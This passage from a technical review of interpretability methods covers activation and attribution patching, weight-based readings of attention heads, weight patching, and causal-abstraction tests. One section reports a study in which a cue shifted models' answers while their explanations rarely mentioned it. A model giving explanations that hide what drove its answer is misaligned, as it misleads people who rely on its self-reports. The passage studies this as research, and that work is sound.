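A later method is meant to account for these reactions without requiring researchers to know the main heads in advance. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw seems to make no difference. The standard solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then ask again whether Suzy's throw made a difference.

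In a network, this means pinning some later components W to their clean values while patching the component of interest:

pinned noising effect = Y(1, M(1), W(1)) − Y(1, M(0), W(1))

In IOI, ordinary noising gave the backup heads a larger effect (0.74) than the main heads (0.14). Averaging over different choices of W reversed the order, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. Unlike ordinary noising, pinning measures how much the component contributes when those later parts can't react, and it is a step towards a path-specific effect. Neither figure is the "true" importance of a head. A developer who wants to know whether deleting the main heads would change the model's behaviour needs the ordinary noising figure.

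Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a large model, so the JuntaLearner algorithm learns which sets to test. Each head has a score for how likely it is to be included in a set. The algorithm draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that belong to sets with large joint effects. It starts with large sets, so that redundant heads can be patched together, and gradually shrinks them.

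They compared it with patching one head at a time, on five tasks in each of three models. The necessity score measures how much of the task performance disappears when small circuits are patched. The specificity score subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

| Method | Necessity, mean | Specificity, mean | Specificity, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
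| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

With one setting per model, the average gain over ordinary patching is tiny. The version with separate settings does better, but using the best-scoring configuration for each task and each score inflates its results. The clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes. On all three models, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better scores than training on single heads. Pinning every eligible later component lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only specificity on Qwen3-1.7B. Pinning explains the IOI reversal well, but so far it hasn't been a reliable way to find better circuits.

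### Different layers for ablation and restoration

Ablation and restoration can also point to different layers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend across the table's columns. In the paper's simpler dataset, the columns are a, b and c, and the label is a·b + c.

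Replacing the whole residual stream with its clean value recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. Any network would give this result, because the patch replaces everything the later layers read. Gupta and colleagues call the result consistent with a highly distributed representation, but it is also consistent with a localized one.

The results for single heads are more informative. Ablating head 2 had its largest effect at layer 0 (0.076 standard deviations), about five times the largest effect of ablating either other head at any layer. Restoring head 2 in a corrupted run had its largest effect at layer 6 (0.228), and restoring the other two heads had similar peak effects (0.228 and 0.196). A possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that later layers depend on what head 2 writes at layer 0, but restoring it alone is not enough, as in the AND case.

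On a second dataset, where the label is the square of the sum of 50 columns, ablating head 2 had the largest effect at layer 16. Gupta and colleagues tentatively suggest that the harder task caused this shift from layer 0. The effect at layer 0 was nearly as large (0.066 against 0.074), so "shift" may be too strong. Heads with the same number in different layers are also normally separate components with their own weights, in which case "head 2" would refer to 18 components. With only two synthetic datasets, the safest conclusion is that the layer with the largest effect depends on both the task and the type of intervention.

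### Components that matter for everything

Some components matter for almost any text a model produces. Ablating them damages the behaviour under study along with everything else, so they will rank near the top by effect size. A mediation claim about a specific fact therefore needs a control for generic importance.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) includes such controls in an evidence standard for claims about self-explanation. Its experiments test whether a model draws on whatever caused its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a cue, a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet at most 6.4% of explanations attributed the answer to it. A model might use the cue to produce an explanation that leaves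 it out, so the text of the explanations can't show whether the model drew on the cue.

Eftekharizadeh looked for the components that carry the cue's effect in two runs of Qwen3-1.7B: the decision pass, which produces the answer, and the explanation pass, which produces the explanation with the answer already fixed. In earlier work on 35 questions with a differently worded cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the decision pass, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. On the explanation pass, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones, so the two results look similar.

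The result failed a check on a separate set of questions, which required the effect to be at least twice its own spread and the top components to recover at least twice as much as random ones. The actual figures were 0.57 and 1.85. Eftekharizadeh also rescored the decision pass by summing the effect over the whole sequence instead of reading it at one position. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. On that measure, generic importance obscured even a strong effect that the same procedure had already localised.

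The explanation-pass result is therefore not evidence that a few components carry the cue into the explanation, or that the model ignores the cue when it explains itself. The cue's total effect on that pass was small, and the information might travel in a form the test couldn't detect. Eftekharizadeh uses the wording "not established" when a control fails.

Under the standard, the random components should match the chosen ones in generic importance, but the sets in this experiment are described as matching only in layer and kind. A more direct control is to measure the damage to unrelated text or other tasks, as the specificity score in *Slaying the Hydra* does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based ranking was among the best at disrupting four of the five target tasks. But its specificity score was negative on three of the five, meaning that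 removing its circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target.

### When gradients replace patches

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. In large models, researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated effect = ∇Y · δ

Here δ is the change the patch would make to the activation, and ∇Y is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly along δ. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the largest part of the error is usually ½ δ · Hδ, where H is again the curvature of the output.

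This error is separate from interaction because it depends on the component's own change, while interaction also depends on changes in other components. In the example Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm, Y is linear in m for either prompt, so the gradient gives the effect of m exactly, as 3 on the corrupted prompt and 7 on the clean one. Patching itself gives these two different effects, so a better approximation to it would not remove the ambiguity.

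Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest effects. Most of the curvature came from later parts of the network, and a neuron's own nonlinearity had almost no correlation with the curvature (0.04), so inspecting a component doesn't show when to distrust the estimate of its effect. In GPT-2 small's IOI task, head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

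They propose a reliability score, the size of the leading error term divided by the size of the estimate. For head 4.11 it was 1.32, above their threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, an older open model, 89% of the components with errors above 50% scored above this threshold, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large. Adding the missing term to the estimate usually reduces the error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%.

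Attribution patching is therefore suitable for choosing which components to patch. Patching only the highest-ranked components will reveal overestimated effects but miss underestimated ones, such as that of head 4.11, so the shortlist should also include flagged components with low scores.

### Wording

A sentence about mediation should give the difference between the prompts, the direction of the patch and the replacement value, with an interval across prompts because effect estimates vary from sample to sample. The figures for head 9.9 show how the direction changes the wording:

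| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.6 | "On these prompt pairs, this head's clean activation is sufficient to raise the logit difference by 2.6." | "The model needs this head." |
| Noising head 9.9 in the clean run lowers it by 0.3 | "With the rest of the model free to react, replacing this head's activation costs 0.3." | "This head contributes little." |
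| Zero ablation of a head lowers the score | "The output depends on this head's contribution." | "This head mediates the effect of the repeated name." |
| Two heads recover 60% and 70% when restored separately | "Each head can restore more than half of the effect." | "Together they explain 130% of the effect", or "one of the measurements is wrong." |
| A few components recover 91% of an effect and beat matched random sets | "On these prompts, these components transmit most of the cue's effect on the answer." | "These components are specific to the cue." |
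| A set of components fails its control | "A cue-specific effect through these components is not established." | "The model does not use the cue here." |
| Attribution patching ranks a head highly | "This head is a candidate for exact patching." | "This head mediates the effect." |

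## The weights implement a role

A role claim states that a component's own parameters perform an operation, such as copying a name. Mediation doesn't show this, because a component can mediate an effect by passing on what earlier layers computed.

Take a head that attends to a single earlier position in both the clean and the corrupted run. If x is the vector at that position, the head writes x · W_OV. Patching in its clean output changes what it writes by

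(x_clean − x_corrupted) · W_OV

The patch replaces this product as a whole, so its effect doesn't show how much of the computation had already happened in x. If earlier layers had computed the answer and stored it at that position, a head that only forwards it could score as highly as a head that computes it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue against inferring a capability's location from activation patching, because a module may look critical as a result of gathering or amplifying signals from elsewhere.

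A role claim has to state what the component receives as well as what it does. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the weights of head 9.6 might implement "copy whichever name this head attends to". Choosing the name is a separate operation that depends on a signal from heads in layers 7 and 8. The same patching result fits both "head 9.6 copies the attended name" and "head 9.6 works out the indirect object", but the head's weights could support only the first.

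### Reading a head from its weights

The QK and OV matrices are products of a head's query, key, value and output weights:

W_QK = W_Q · W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V · W_O

In GPT-2 small, each product has 768 rows and 768 columns, but everything passes through the head's 64 internal dimensions, so the head can read and write only a small part of the residual stream. The entries of these products mean little by themselves, because they relate one direction in the stream to another. To get something readable, researchers send tokens through the product. If W_E holds the embedding of every token and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then

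W_E · W_OV · W_U

gives one number for each pair of tokens. It is the amount by which the head directly raises the second token's logit when it attends fully to the first. No prompt is necessary. For an invented head and a vocabulary of three tokens, the result might be:

| Attended token | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Effect on "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "John" | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
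| "store" | −0.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

The large numbers on the diagonal show that the head copies, meaning that it mainly raises the logit of whichever token it attends to. Suppose the head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary", 15% to "John" and 5% to "store". It then adds 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.27 to the logit for "Mary" and 0.79 to the logit for "John", which raises the logit difference by 2.48. If the diagonal were strongly negative, the head would suppress the tokens it attends to.

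The test has to compare each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. A head that added 4 to both names whenever it attended to either would have a positive diagonal, but it wouldn't favour "Mary" over "John". GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so researchers usually report the share of tokens whose own entry ranks at or near the extreme of its row.

The QK product allows a similar test of where the head attends, but the researcher must choose a query. In the first layer, the residual stream at the current position mostly holds the current token. By the tenth layer, it also holds a developing prediction of the next token, and a head might respond to either.

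### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, used these tests on head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the correct name's logit in IOI, which seemed odd because the model does the task well. McDougall and colleagues propose a more general role. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which makes "war" more probable.

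They tested the two halves of the role separately. They used the first MLP layer's output for each token instead of the token's raw embedding, because that output is closer to what later heads read.

- **Writing.** For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts its own logit among the ten that the head lowers most.
- **Attention.** For the query, they used the unembedding vector of a token, the direction that raises that token's logit. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the same token.

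Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token might also produce the attention result. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the current token's processed embedding as the query. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

Both results come from idealised inputs that contain one token each. A check of the writing half on real text used cases where the head attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78.2% of these cases, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

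They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the account covers. They built a reduced version of the head that could do nothing except suppress copying. From each earlier token, it kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. It also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the output from all others with an average. The score compares this with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

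effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

Here D is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. If removing the head shifts the predictions by 0.100 and using the reduced head shifts them by 0.023, the account explains 77% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%, averaged over an open copy of GPT-2's training data. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it was 88.1%.

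Restricting only the attention kept 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output kept 81.1%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the output, which suggests that the head's output does more than suppress the attended token.

The 76.9% depends only partly on the weights, because the reduced head selects tokens using the model's predictions on each prompt and keeps the attention that the real head pays to them. A stricter version, which limited the query to the unembedding directions of tokens, preserved less. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much. Even so, the evidence for this role is unusually strong, because the weights, the behaviour on real text and the reduced head all support it.

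The role also explains part of the self-repair in IOI. Removing the heads that copy "Mary" removes the prediction that the negative heads were suppressing, so the negative heads stop writing against the correct answer. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. When McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on all heads of GPT-2 medium, the two that stood out were among the three that write most strongly against the correct name in IOI. They had used the weights to identify heads that researchers would otherwise find by running prompts.

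### Modular addition

The most complete account of a role in the weights comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer only to add two numbers modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 wraps around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest almost perfectly.

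They found that the network treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and add this to the logit for c.

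The last expression equals 1, its maximum, when c is the correct answer. One frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, an answer off by one still gets 0.998. The network instead adds the values at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would get 5 and an answer off by one would get about −2.

Each step leaves a trace in a different part of the network:

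| Step | Where it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convert numbers to sines and cosines | Embedding matrix | Only 6 of 56 frequencies have a non-negligible size |
| Combine the angles | Attention heads and MLP layer | Along the relevant directions, neuron activations match the predicted functions of a + b, with 93% to 98% of variance explained |
| Compare with each answer | Product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding matrix | Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, reproduce the matrix with an error under 0.55% of its size |

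The first and last steps are visible in the weights alone, but the neurons in the middle step are nonlinear, so Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to their activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Relying on fitted formulas is less of a weakness here than it would be in a language model, because the researchers could check every possible input.

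They tested the account by replacing or removing parts of the network:

- Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss.
- Removing those ten directions and keeping everything else raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially. Removing all the others lowered it by 70%.

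The improvements barely change the network's predictions, because the loss was already close to zero before it was halved. The strongest evidence is that performance collapses when the ten directions are removed and is nearly perfect when only they are kept.

Ablating the frequencies during training gave further support. The network first memorised its training pairs. From about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies but still performed poorly on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs then improved suddenly as it lost what it had memorised.

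### Choosing a basis

The frequencies are visible only because Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The wrong transform can hide an equally simple algorithm. In networks trained on modular multiplication, the same analysis showed a dense mixture of frequencies, which made the algorithm look complicated. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the transform.

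Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. A transform that orders the numbers by exponent instead of size gives a few clear frequencies again. The network reduces multiplication to addition, which it can do by rotation. A weight matrix that looks disordered is therefore weak evidence that the network has no simple algorithm.

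### Two accounts of the same networks

Even when researchers find clear structure in the weights, they can disagree about what it computes. The best-known case concerns networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the rearrangements of five objects form a group, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Modular addition is also a group operation.

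Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), extended the rotation algorithm to other groups. According to the summary of their account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the network treats group elements as linear operators and composes them. It represents each element x by a matrix R(x), chosen so that R(a)R(b) = R(ab). The account predicts that the network forms R(ab), and that the logit for an answer c follows the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel to the identity. For modular addition, R(x) is a rotation by wx and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), the same cosine as before.

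Stander and colleagues (2024) explained the networks through cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and its cosets divide the whole group's elements into blocks of equal size. In their account, each neuron detects which block an element belongs to, and the network combines many such tests to find the answer. If they are right, a neuron's response should stay the same when an input element is swapped for another from the same block.

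These predictions can both be true of the same neuron. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, three rotations and three reflections, and a 2 × 2 matrix R(x) describes each symmetry x. Let v be the arrow from the centre to the top corner, so that R(x)v points to wherever x moves that corner. Because there are only three corners, R(x)v takes only three values, each shared by a pair of one rotation and one reflection, called a coset. A neuron that reads R(x)v contains matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues would expect. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher therefore has to test what the network does next, such as whether it multiplies the matrices.

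Lan and colleagues cite this dispute in arguing for better auditing. In the third study, Wilson Wu and colleagues found both accounts partly right.

Their study used a stricter test, the compact proof, which uses an explanation of the weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy with less computation than running every input. Rearrangements of five objects form a group of 120 elements, which gives 14,400 input pairs, few enough to run them all and get the exact accuracy. The proof saves computation by working out the most that the parts of the weights left out of the explanation could lower the accuracy, and subtracting that amount. If the explanation misses something important, the amount subtracted is so large that the guarantee is useless.

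Wilson Wu and colleagues obtained strong guarantees for many, but not all, of their networks. A strong guarantee is better evidence than a high correlation between the weights and a predicted pattern, because it covers every input and accounts for what the explanation omits. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong for that network or the estimate of the possible damage may be too pessimistic. A guarantee concerns accuracy, so it can't rule out a second description of the same weights that supports an equally good proof.

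### Moving weights between models

All the readings so far require a hypothesis about the operation. Sun and colleagues developed a method, weight patching, that needs only two versions of a model with the same architecture, one of which is stronger in the capability being studied. They used base models and versions trained further to follow instructions. They replaced the weights of a single head or neuron in the base model with those from the trained version, kept the prompt fixed, and measured what changed. Activation patching, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and imports the result of a computation.

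The outcome couldn't be a single logit, because following an instruction such as "write in capitals" affects a whole answer. They therefore averaged the difference in the trained model's residual stream between prompts with the instruction and prompts without it. Adding the resulting direction to the base model recovered some of the instruction-following behaviour. They then scored each weight patch by how far it moved the base model's stream towards that direction:

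effect = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

where F is the similarity between the stream and the direction. This has the same form as the recovery score.

For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching mostly identified neurons in the early layers, with little overlap. Ablating a few of the heads ranked highest by activation patching badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Ablating and restoring the early neurons ranked highest by weight patching both had strong effects. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. Claims about a component's role have to avoid confusing these two functions.

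As a further check, the researchers traced backwards from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supply them. Across six tasks, these neurons overlapped with the weight-patched neurons by 35% on average. Some overlap was likely anyway, because both rankings use the same weight changes and the same target score. In a more independent test, copying only the top 5% of components into the base model restored a substantial part of the instruction-following performance. Components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching.

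The method detects only what further training changed. A head that copies names equally well in both models would score close to zero, even if the task depended on it. The comparison between neurons and attention heads may also favour neurons, because Sun and colleagues replaced all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights. They didn't replace the key and value weights because some models share them among heads. A positive score shows that the changed weights help to produce the direction, but doesn't identify the operation they perform.

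Testing every neuron is also slow, taking about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate reduced this to less than half a minute for each model, but it found only 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

### Several operations in one head

The phrase "the role of head 9.6" assumes that a head has one role. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, question this by splitting each weight product with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

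W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads how much of the input lies along one direction, u, and writes that amount, scaled by σ, along another direction, v. One piece of an OV matrix could copy names while another writes something unrelated.

To find the pieces that matter for a task, they gave each one a mask value between 0 and 1. A piece received its normal input at 1 and the input from a corrupted prompt at 0. They trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few pieces as possible. On IOI, a small share of the pieces closely reproduced the original behaviour, and several of these were in the heads that copy names. In a task on gendered pronouns, some directions consistently pushed the model towards "he" or "she", and scaling them changed its predictions in a controlled way.

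This is good evidence that a head is often too large a unit for a role claim, but weaker evidence that each piece is one operation. The decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's own operations are perpendicular. If two pieces have equal strength, the choice of directions isn't unique. Ahmad and colleagues also found some directions hard to interpret.

A head can also be divided into its attention pattern (QK) and the content it writes (OV). Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested these parts separately for heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols appear in a prompt. They ran prompts with few and many copies of one symbol, then patched one part at a time between the runs. A score of 1 means that the patch fully reproduces the effect of changing the count.

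| Order of the symbols | Attention only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| All of the counted symbol first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| All of the counted symbol last | 0.72 | 0.61 |

In three of the four arrangements, the content mattered much more than the attention. In the last, both had large effects, which add up to 1.33, so the scores aren't shares of a total. The patches use activations, so they narrow down which half of a head to study but don't show that its weights do the counting. An earlier layer could have counted the symbols and stored the result in the vectors that the head reads.

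### Limits

The token-to-token matrix leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component and before the unembedding. If other components double the length of the final residual stream, an entry of 4.0 in the matrix adds only about 2.0 to the logit. The weights show which tokens a head favours, but the size of the effect depends on the prompt.

MLP layers are harder to interpret from their weights than attention heads. A head applies the same OV matrix to every input, while a neuron responds nonlinearly, so no single matrix gives an MLP layer's effect on all inputs. Even for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues needed activations to describe the MLP's computation.

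The inputs in these tests are also cleaner than real ones. Models can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. A head that reads one feature therefore also picks up a little of many others. If ten other features are active and each overlaps with the head's direction by 0.1, together they can have as much influence as the intended feature. McDougall and colleagues saw a related problem when studying self-repair. Backup heads barely responded to the correct name's unembedding direction, so something else in the residual stream had to control them.

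Finally, weights can implement an operation that the model doesn't use. In the modular addition network, the embedding matrix contains a sixth frequency that later layers mostly don't use. A head can also have an OV matrix that copies perfectly but attend to an irrelevant token throughout the task. A claim about a component's role in a task therefore needs evidence from the weights that it performs the operation and evidence from an intervention that the operation affects the output on that task.

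### Wording

| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| A head's OV matrix has a dominant positive diagonal | "When this head attends to a token, it directly raises that token's logit." | "This head copies the name in IOI." |
| The reduced version of head 10.7 keeps 76.9% of its effect | "On text like the training data, copy suppression accounts for about 77% of this head's direct effect, measured by KL divergence." | "The head suppresses copying 77% of the time", or "the weights alone explain 77% of the head." |
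| Five frequencies are necessary and sufficient for modular addition | "This network adds by combining rotations at five frequencies." | "Transformers add this way." |
| A Fourier transform of the weights shows no clear pattern | "The weights are not sparse in this basis." | "The network has no simple algorithm." |
| A neuron is constant on cosets | "This neuron does not distinguish elements of the same coset." | "The network does not represent elements as matrices." |
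| Importing a neuron's trained weights restores part of the instruction direction | "Training changed this neuron in a way that helps produce the direction." | "This neuron implements instruction following." |
| A few singular directions preserve a head's behaviour on a task | "These directions are enough for the head's contribution to this task." | "The head performs exactly this many operations." |

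## Testing a role by what it predicts

When a component's weights are too hard to read, researchers can test its supposed role by checking what that role predicts. They name a variable that the component supposedly holds, such as a running total, and an algorithm that uses it. They then replace the variable's value with its value from another input and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is stricter than the patching tests described so far, which only required the output to move towards the source prompt's answer, because the algorithm predicts one specific output, and that output is often not the right answer to either prompt.

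### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats an algorithm as a graph in which each variable depends on earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a researcher can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable affects the output in the same way as changing the matching part.

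An interchange intervention makes the same change in both:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. In the algorithm, compute the variable on the source input, put that value into the run on the base input, and note the output.
3. In the network, copy the matching activation from the source run into the base run, and note the output.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which they agree.

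For example, suppose a network adds three numbers. It might compute (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), and its ordinary answers can't show which, because both give the same total. The hypothesis is that it computes a + b first and stores the result at the position of the second number. A language model processes text from left to right, so that position can't contain information about c.

The base input is 4 + 1 + 6, with the answer 11. If the source prompt begins with 2 + 3, the swapped value is 5, the same as before, so the answer should stay at 11. If the source begins with 2 + 2, the swapped value is 4, and the answer should become 4 + 6 = 10. Other accounts of the site make different predictions:

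| What the site holds | Output after the swap from 2 + 3 | Output after the swap from 2 + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum a + b | 11 | 10 |
| Only a | 9 | 9 |
| Only b | 13 | 12 |
| Both a and b, not yet added | 11 | 10 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 11 | 11 |
| Nothing specific, but any swap lowers the answer by 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, the swap from 2 + 2 gives the predicted 10 even though the patch only disrupts the computation. The swap from 2 + 3 reveals the disruption because it changes the numbers but not their sum. Passing this control is not evidence by itself, since a site that the model ignores also passes.

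Even together, the two swaps don't show whether a site holds the sum or holds both numbers for a later layer to add. To find out, a researcher could look for a part of the activation that carries only *a*. If the numbers are still separate, swapping in only that part from 2 + 2 would give 2 + 1 + 6 = 9.

The choice of pairs also affects the score. If half the pairs have equal sums, a site that has no effect on the model's output gets an IIA of 50%.

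### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so that no set of neurons holds it alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for a new set of coordinates in which the variable is separate. It applies a map φ to the activation, swaps the first k coordinates, and maps the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(first k coordinates of φ(h_source), remaining coordinates of φ(h_base))

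In the standard version, φ is a rotation, or a rotation combined with a reflection. When k = 1, the swap is the patch along a single direction described earlier. Gradient descent adjusts φ, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) takes its training target from the hypothesis, so it searches for the alignment that best fits the hypothesis. A high score is therefore much better evidence if the same search gives a low score for an algorithm that the network can't be using.

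### The flexible-map objection

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, as with text.
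- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match with the algorithm's variables.

A swap combines coordinates from two inputs, which usually gives a state that neither input produces. A sufficiently flexible φ⁻¹ can send each such state to whichever activation gives the predicted answer. The map then works like a lookup table, and the agreement gives no evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

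The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks of various sizes and scored the maps on held-out pairs.

In one experiment, a small network decided whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The proposed algorithm checked each pair separately and then compared the two results. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two intermediate results are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

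They then turned to IOI in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

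Linear maps behaved much better in this experiment. Their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

The non-linear maps did not work for every algorithm. In the vector task, IIA stayed around 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the information seems to be present in the network. Finding a map is therefore harder in practice than the proof might suggest, but the results on random networks still show that high IIA alone is not evidence of an algorithm.

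### Are linear maps enough?

One reply is that perfect maps of this kind overfit. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that it would work on unseen inputs. But their experiments already used held-out pairs, so a test set drawn the same way as the training set is too weak a safeguard.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks encode variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this choice a dilemma, because keeping the restriction may miss real variables but dropping it makes the test nearly uninformative. So far, the restriction seems to miss little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. There is one clear case in small recurrent networks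 trained to repeat sequences, and a disputed one in a model trained on the board game Othello. This is only moderately reassuring, because researchers mostly search with linear tools, which tend to miss non-linear variables.

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that link a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Their example is the false rule that a woman takes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One records gender, which the model doesn't use when choosing the verb, and the other records number, where a positive value means plural. These values are invented for illustration:

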